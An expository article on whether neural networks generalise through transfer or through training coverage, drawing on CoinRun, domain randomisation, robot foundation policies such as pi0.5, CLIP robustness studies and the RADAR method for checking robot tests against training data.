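The CoinRun agents cannot have succeeded by memorising levels. The generator accepts about 4.3 billion seeds, and the 16,000 training levels used roughly one in 270,000 of them. Those levels still covered the ways levels vary, such as length and number of obstacles.

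*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to the 16 Procgen games. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and moved on only when they completed one. They became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

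All these tests drew new levels from the generator used in training, so they measure generalisation within one environment. They show that varied training levels can lead an agent to learn a more general skill instead of memorising routes, but not how far that skill extends beyond the kinds of variation in training.

### Unrealistic simulations and real rooms

Domain randomisation applies the same idea to appearance. Engineers randomly vary a simulator's colours, textures and lighting, hoping that a network trained there will also work in the real world. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces this approach to Jakobi, who in 1997 proposed completely randomising every part of a simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomising every part that does.

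Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, taught a drone to fly indoors by training a network in simulated corridors with random wall textures, lights and furniture. The network learned to predict from a single image which directions would lead to a collision. The drone then flew in two real buildings without further training. It collided 6 times in 164 metres in one building and 4 times in 55 metres in the other, where the corridors were narrower. A simpler controller, which only looked for open space within a metre, collided 13 times in 162 metres and 7 times in 53 metres.

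Both controllers had learned from randomised images, so this comparison does not show that randomisation helped. Sadeghi and Levine tested that separately by training networks to find open space and running them on 620 real images. The network trained on random textures did better than networks trained on fixed ones, and clearly better than a network trained on a realistic scan of corridors similar to those in the test images. For this task, varied images were therefore more useful than realistic ones.

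The drone also flew up part of a staircase, although the simulator had no stairs. But it crashed into a glass door that reflected the corridor behind the drone, and the simulator had no such doors either.

Real photographs may have contributed to these results. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, describe the drone's network as pre-trained on ImageNet. Their own experiment is less open to this explanation because they also trained networks from scratch.

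Tobin and colleagues trained networks in simulation to locate a simple object, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. The simulator gave every surface a random plain colour, gradient or checkerboard pattern, and varied the lights, the camera and the number of other objects. The resulting images did not look realistic. On 480 real webcam images, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot that used two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

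Pre-training on ImageNet helped when there were few simulated images. When there were many, networks trained from scratch did nearly as well, and better for some objects. These networks were trained without any real images, so their results on real images are good evidence that learning can carry over to an environment that looks different. Errors were larger on real images, however, so performance did not fully carry over.

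The number of textures mattered a great deal. With 10,000 training images, performance fell significantly when the simulator used fewer than 1,000 combinations of textures and lighting. Tobin and colleagues also removed some kinds of variation from training and measured the average error on real images, in centimetres:

| Training | Object alone | With other objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
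| Full randomisation | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No random image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Networks trained without other objects in the scene were almost as accurate as usual when the object was alone. When other objects were present, their error was four times as large as with full randomisation. As the coverage explanation would predict, random colours and lighting had not taught them to ignore clutter. But the networks did not need to train on every difference between simulated and real images. They still worked on real images that showed cables and tape on the floor, which the simulated floor lacked.

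### Why random variation helps

Randomisation works by making appearance useless for predicting the right answer. Suppose a network estimates an object's position x from two numbers, the position itself and a colour c that is irrelevant to the task:

estimate = w₁x + w₂c.

The network should learn w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Whether training leads it there depends on how c varies:

- **The colour never changes.** If c is always 0, w₂ has no effect on the training error, so it could take any value.
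- **The colour follows the position.** If c always equals x, any two weights that add up to 1 give a perfect score. The network may rely entirely on colour, which is a shortcut.
- **The colour is random.** If x and c are independent and both average 0, the average squared error is (1 − w₁)² × Var(x) + w₂² × Var(c), where Var is the variance. Any use of colour now increases the error, so training pushes w₂ towards 0.

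For example, if w₂ is 0.5, a new colour with c = 4 shifts the estimate by 2 units. Training with a fixed colour would never reveal this problem, but with random colours that have a variance of 1, this weight would add 0.25 to the average squared error in training.

In this simple model, a network that ignores colour over the training range ignores it everywhere, because w₂ is the same for every colour. Real networks are more flexible, so one could ignore every wall colour from black to white in plain mazes and still react strongly to the texture of a hedge. If training included only a few styles, the network could also learn a separate rule for each, which may be why Tobin and colleagues needed so many textures.

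Training environments also have to vary in a way that separates the intended goal from anything that coincides with it. Training on thousands of different CoinRun levels gave the agent no incentive to prefer the coin to the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end.

The diversity hypothesis applies similar reasoning to the features inside a network. It holds that interpretable ones, such as a feature that responds to enemies, usually appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data varies enough at that level. CoinRun networks trained on more game levels had a larger share of features that researchers judged interpretable, and they also succeeded more often on new game levels. The clearest features responded to objects, whose arrangement the game randomises. Simpler features seemed to be mostly memorised colour patterns, of which CoinRun has only a handful.

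If the hypothesis is right, training on many layouts drawn in one style should produce good features for layout but fragile ones for colour and texture. A network trained on 100,000 plain mazes might plan routes very well but fail to recognise a hedge as a wall. The evidence is limited, though. The ratings were subjective, and the people who proposed the hypothesis considered it highly unproven. Using randomly generated pictures in CoinRun also did not noticeably improve the results of one method of visualising the network's features.

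### Robots in new homes and agents in new games

The strongest evidence for transfer now comes from much larger models. *π0.5* (2025) introduces a robot policy of the same name and tests it on multi-stage household tasks, using only mock homes and three real homes that were absent from its training. Its developers at Physical Intelligence also varied the number of places in the training data. With about 100, the policy did roughly as well as a version trained on data from the test homes themselves.

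Early agents never came close to this practical success, but new homes can differ from the training homes in the same way that new CoinRun levels differ from the training levels. A home with unfamiliar cupboards looks different from each of 100 training homes, yet it may lie well within the range of kitchens and bedrooms they cover, which would make it, in Kirk and colleagues' terms, a new context from the same distribution. A better test of transfer would be a place that few homes resemble, such as a ship's galley or a kitchen drawn as a cartoon.

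In *ΔWAM*, π0.5 performed much worse under green light. Green light is rare in homes, so π0.5's training probably included little of it. The result suggests that π0.5 does have limits in conditions its training rarely covered, though it comes from only three trials.

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is an agent built on the company's Gemini model that follows instructions in 3D games. It can also act in games that its developers held out of its training, including a research version of Minecraft, and in worlds that another model, Genie 3, generates on request. But images of Minecraft are very common online, so Gemini has probably seen many of them. The generated worlds are better evidence of transfer because the agent could not have trained on those exact worlds, although their visual styles may be familiar.

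### Training on one benchmark and testing on altered versions

With π0.5, both the images and the robot's movements came from varied data. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) separate the two more clearly in *StarVLA-α*. They took Qwen3-VL, a model pre-trained on images and text, added a small network that outputs movements, and trained the combined model on robot tasks, without any earlier training on robot data.

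One version was trained only on the standard LIBERO tasks, where it succeeded about 98% of the time. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters those tasks, its success rate averaged 77.8%, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. It succeeded about 95% of the time with new lighting or backgrounds, but less than half the time when the camera moved.

The policy learned these movements from a narrow set of demonstrations, and they still worked under many new appearances. The policy therefore transferred what it learned, even if Qwen3-VL had already seen thousands of similar tables and lamps. This also fits the view that a finding carries over to new environments to the extent that the network's representation of images does.

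To measure what pre-training contributes, Ye and colleagues trained a model with the same design but random initial weights. They used several sets of robot tasks together and tested on the standard versions of each:

| Test | Random initial weights | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 77.5% | 97.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, varied scenes | 59.8% | 87.8% |
| RoboCasa-GR1 | 28.8% | 57.3% |

Pre-training clearly helped, but these tests do not show how much of the success under new appearances depends on it. Measuring this would require testing the randomly initialised model on LIBERO-Plus too. Without pre-training, the model was much worse even on familiar scenes, so a fair comparison would also need to account for that difference.

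To check whether more robot data would help, Ye and colleagues then trained the model on an extra collection of demonstrations before the target tasks. RoboTwin uses two-armed robots, and RoboCasa-GR1 uses a humanoid.

| Extra robot data | RoboTwin, few target demonstrations | RoboTwin, many | RoboCasa-GR1, many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 88.2% | 53.8% |
| Open X-Embodiment, from many kinds of robot | 30.2% | 83.6% | 27.8% |
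| InternData-A1, partly from the same robots as RoboTwin | 63.6% | 88.6% | 35.4% |
| Randomised RoboTwin scenes | 79.7% | 88.8% | 33.3% |

Extra data helped most when it closely matched the target tasks and when there were few target demonstrations. All three collections made the humanoid robot perform worse. A large and varied dataset therefore did not automatically produce a general skill, and the results look more like coverage of more cases than transfer.

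Success on RoboCasa-GR1 also rose from 53.8% to 57.3% when the researchers combined the data from all the target tasks to train one model. These comparisons mix differences in robots, tasks and appearance, so they do not isolate the effect of varied images.

Ye and colleagues also trained the model on three tasks with a real robot arm. When sorting waste, it succeeded 87.5% of the time with familiar objects and 85% with new ones. When picking up coloured eggs, it succeeded 77.1% of the time in familiar conditions, 68% with new colours and 81.9% with new positions. The largest drop was in placing an egg in a given row and column of a carton, where success fell from 91.3% to 68.8% for combinations of row and column that were absent from training.

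### What failed in a navigation test

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, Salimpour and Hazara (2026) trained five policies to drive a wheeled robot in simulation, then tested them while changing one aspect of the task at a time. Two of them, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, did fairly well in the conditions they had trained on. The other three were unreliable even in those conditions, so their failures when the task changed are weak evidence about generalisation.

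GR00T succeeded more than about 70% of the time in new scenes, with a moved camera, and from new starting and target positions. It also reached its goals in three trials on a real robot, with no training outside the simulator. Other changes caused much more trouble:

- **New distances and angles.** No policy reliably followed commands with unfamiliar numbers, such as moving forward by 2.5 metres.
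- **New target objects.** All the policies had difficulty finding kinds of object that were not among the training targets.
- **A new order.** Only π0.5 could follow familiar targets in a new order, and it did not always complete the sequence.
- **Memory.** No policy showed clear evidence of remembering where an object was once it had left the camera's view.
- **General knowledge.** Every policy failed at instructions such as driving to Finland's flag.

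Changes of appearance were therefore among the easier tests for GR00T. Simple coverage does not easily explain the failure with the flag. Web images include many labelled flags, so a model pre-trained on them has very probably seen Finland's, but that was not enough to make the robot drive to it. Pre-training can cover an image without covering the link between the image and an action, which the policy has to learn from robot data.

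The failure with new distances supports the same conclusion. Driving 2.5 metres may involve no unfamiliar images, but the policies had not learned how numbers relate to distance in general, and broad visual training could not fix this.

### Did CLIP already see the test images?

Researchers have studied coverage most directly in CLIP, which learned to match internet images with their captions. CLIP does much better on sketches and other unusual images than its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would predict. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes, which were the amount of training data, its source, the training objective, the use of text in training and the use of text in testing. Most of the advantage came from the more diverse source of the images, and the other factors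 contributed little or nothing.

Both explanations fit that result. CLIP might have learned to ignore style by training on diverse images, or its training images might have included sketches like those in the tests.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these possibilities in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They started with LAION, a very large collection of captioned internet images, and removed images that closely resembled the test images until the rest were no more similar to the tests than ImageNet's training images are. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests, but its overall performance stayed high. Close matches therefore cannot explain most of CLIP's advantage.

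A later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed whole styles from the training data instead. The researchers separated natural photographs in LAION from renditions such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP models on only one kind. They found that a significant part of CLIP's performance on a style came from training images in that style, and concluded that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalisation to new styles.

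The two results are compatible. Removing the sketches most similar to a test sketch leaves many others from which a model can learn how drawings represent things, whereas removing every drawing leaves none. Similarly, a network trained on thousands of other gardens could probably manage without images of one particular garden maze, but a network that had never seen a garden might do much worse.

CLIP seems to generalise well to new images in styles that its training covers, and less well to styles that its training lacks. This goes beyond memorising images but falls short of a general ability to ignore appearance. The evidence comes from image recognition tests, so it does not show how much performance a robot policy built on such a model would lose in an unfamiliar style.

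### Checking a robot test against its training data

For robots, researchers usually decide by judgement whether a test counts as new. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, propose a way to check. Their method, RADAR, compares a test with the demonstrations in the training data and puts it into one of three categories:

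- **In-distribution:** some demonstration has nearly the same starting image and the right movements for the test.
- **Visual generalisation:** some demonstration has the right movements, but none of these looks the same.
- **Behavioural generalisation:** no demonstration has the right movements.

A robot dataset can contain more than a million demonstrations, so RADAR first uses the internal representations of an existing robot policy to select the few dozen closest to the test. A vision-language model then compares the starting image and instruction of each one with those of the test. It describes differences, such as in the background or the positions of objects, and judges whether those differences would require different movements. The results for all the selected demonstrations determine the category.

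Gao and colleagues checked the method on more than 2,300 variations of three kinds of task, for which they knew the correct categories. The table shows how often the method was right with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the vision-language model.

| Correct category | Picking up and placing | Unzipping a lunch bag | Folding a dress |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 94.9% | 93.8% | 98.0% |
| Visual | 82.7% | 71.4% | 33.3% |
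| Behavioural | 100.0% | 54.0% | 33.3% |
| Overall | 92.5% | 72.8% | 55.2% |

The method worked well when differences were easy to see, but it was much less reliable when they were subtle, such as a slightly rotated bag or a slightly larger dress. It also uses only observations from the start of each task, so it can miss differences that appear later.

The researchers then applied RADAR to tests that other people had designed. For 35 tests based on the public dataset Bridge V2, its categories matched the original human ones 77.1% of the time. With a private dataset of more than a million demonstrations, RADAR classified some tests that had been labelled in-distribution as tests of visual generalisation, because people sometimes appeared in the background of the scenes.

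The search step also provides some evidence for transfer. To recognise a visual test, RADAR must find demonstrations that look different but require the same movements. The codes of π0.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device were much better for this than those of DINOv3, which had no robot training. A version of the Google model trained on a quarter of its robot data did worse than the full version. More varied robot training therefore seems to produce codes that group scenes by the movements they require, even for scenes that were not in the policy's training data. A policy would need such codes to treat the garden maze like the plain one.

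RADAR cannot determine whether pre-training already covered a new appearance. It compares a test with robot demonstrations, but most web images have no movements attached. It could therefore count a test as visual generalisation even if the model had seen thousands of similar kitchens online. Many companies also keep their training data private, so outside researchers cannot compare a test with either the robot data or the pre-training data.

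### Success after pre-training and the narrow case

Robots now cope with new homes, but this does not show that a network trained only on plain mazes would cope with gardens, because the two networks had very different training. The argument from missing training signal assumes that garden images had almost no chance of appearing in training. Suppose a web collection has two billion images, and one in 100,000 shows a garden. A model pre-trained on it would have seen 20,000 gardens, so the assumption would be false for that model. The robots' success therefore neither supports nor refutes the argument for a network that has seen only plain mazes.

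A fair test of the narrow case would start from random weights and use only plain mazes. The early Breakout and Control Suite experiments were close to this, and their agents usually failed when backgrounds changed. Tobin and colleagues also started from random weights and succeeded, but they trained on thousands of varied textures. Their result shows that a network can cope with a new appearance without training on web images, but not that it can do so without any variety in training.

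If a policy's robot training used only plain mazes and it then solves garden mazes, the skill it learned in one environment has carried over to another, with the help of an encoder whose pre-training covered both. This is relevant evidence for anyone planning to use such an encoder. It would be misleading only as evidence about networks without that pre-training.

### When coverage is enough

For an engineer, it may not matter whether a robot succeeds through transfer or coverage. If the robot will work in ordinary homes and its training covers their range, its results on held-out homes are a reasonable guide to how well it will perform. Adding missing cases can also be easier than finding a network that doesn't need them. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels did much to correct the CoinRun agent's goal, and adding demonstrations from moved cameras greatly improved robots'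 success with new viewpoints.

Covering every combination of conditions in training would be impractical. Suppose scenes vary in ten ways, such as lighting and table colour, with ten possibilities for each, which gives ten billion combinations. A training set of 10,000 random scenes would include only about one in a million of them, but would show each possibility about 1,000 times. A network that works across all the combinations has therefore learned something more general than its training cases, even though every part of each scene appeared in training.

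Networks generalise imperfectly to new combinations of familiar conditions. The egg-carton robot was trained on every row and every column, but its performance fell by more than 20 percentage points on new combinations of them. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes to LIBERO scenes reduced performance more than their separate effects would predict. A developer who has covered each condition separately still needs to test them together.

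The other difficulty is that nobody can list everything a robot will encounter. If a home robot did 20 tasks a day, and one task in 1,000 involved something its training did not cover, it would face such a case about every 50 days. That may be acceptable for a robot that might drop a sock, but much less so for a drone approaching a glass door.
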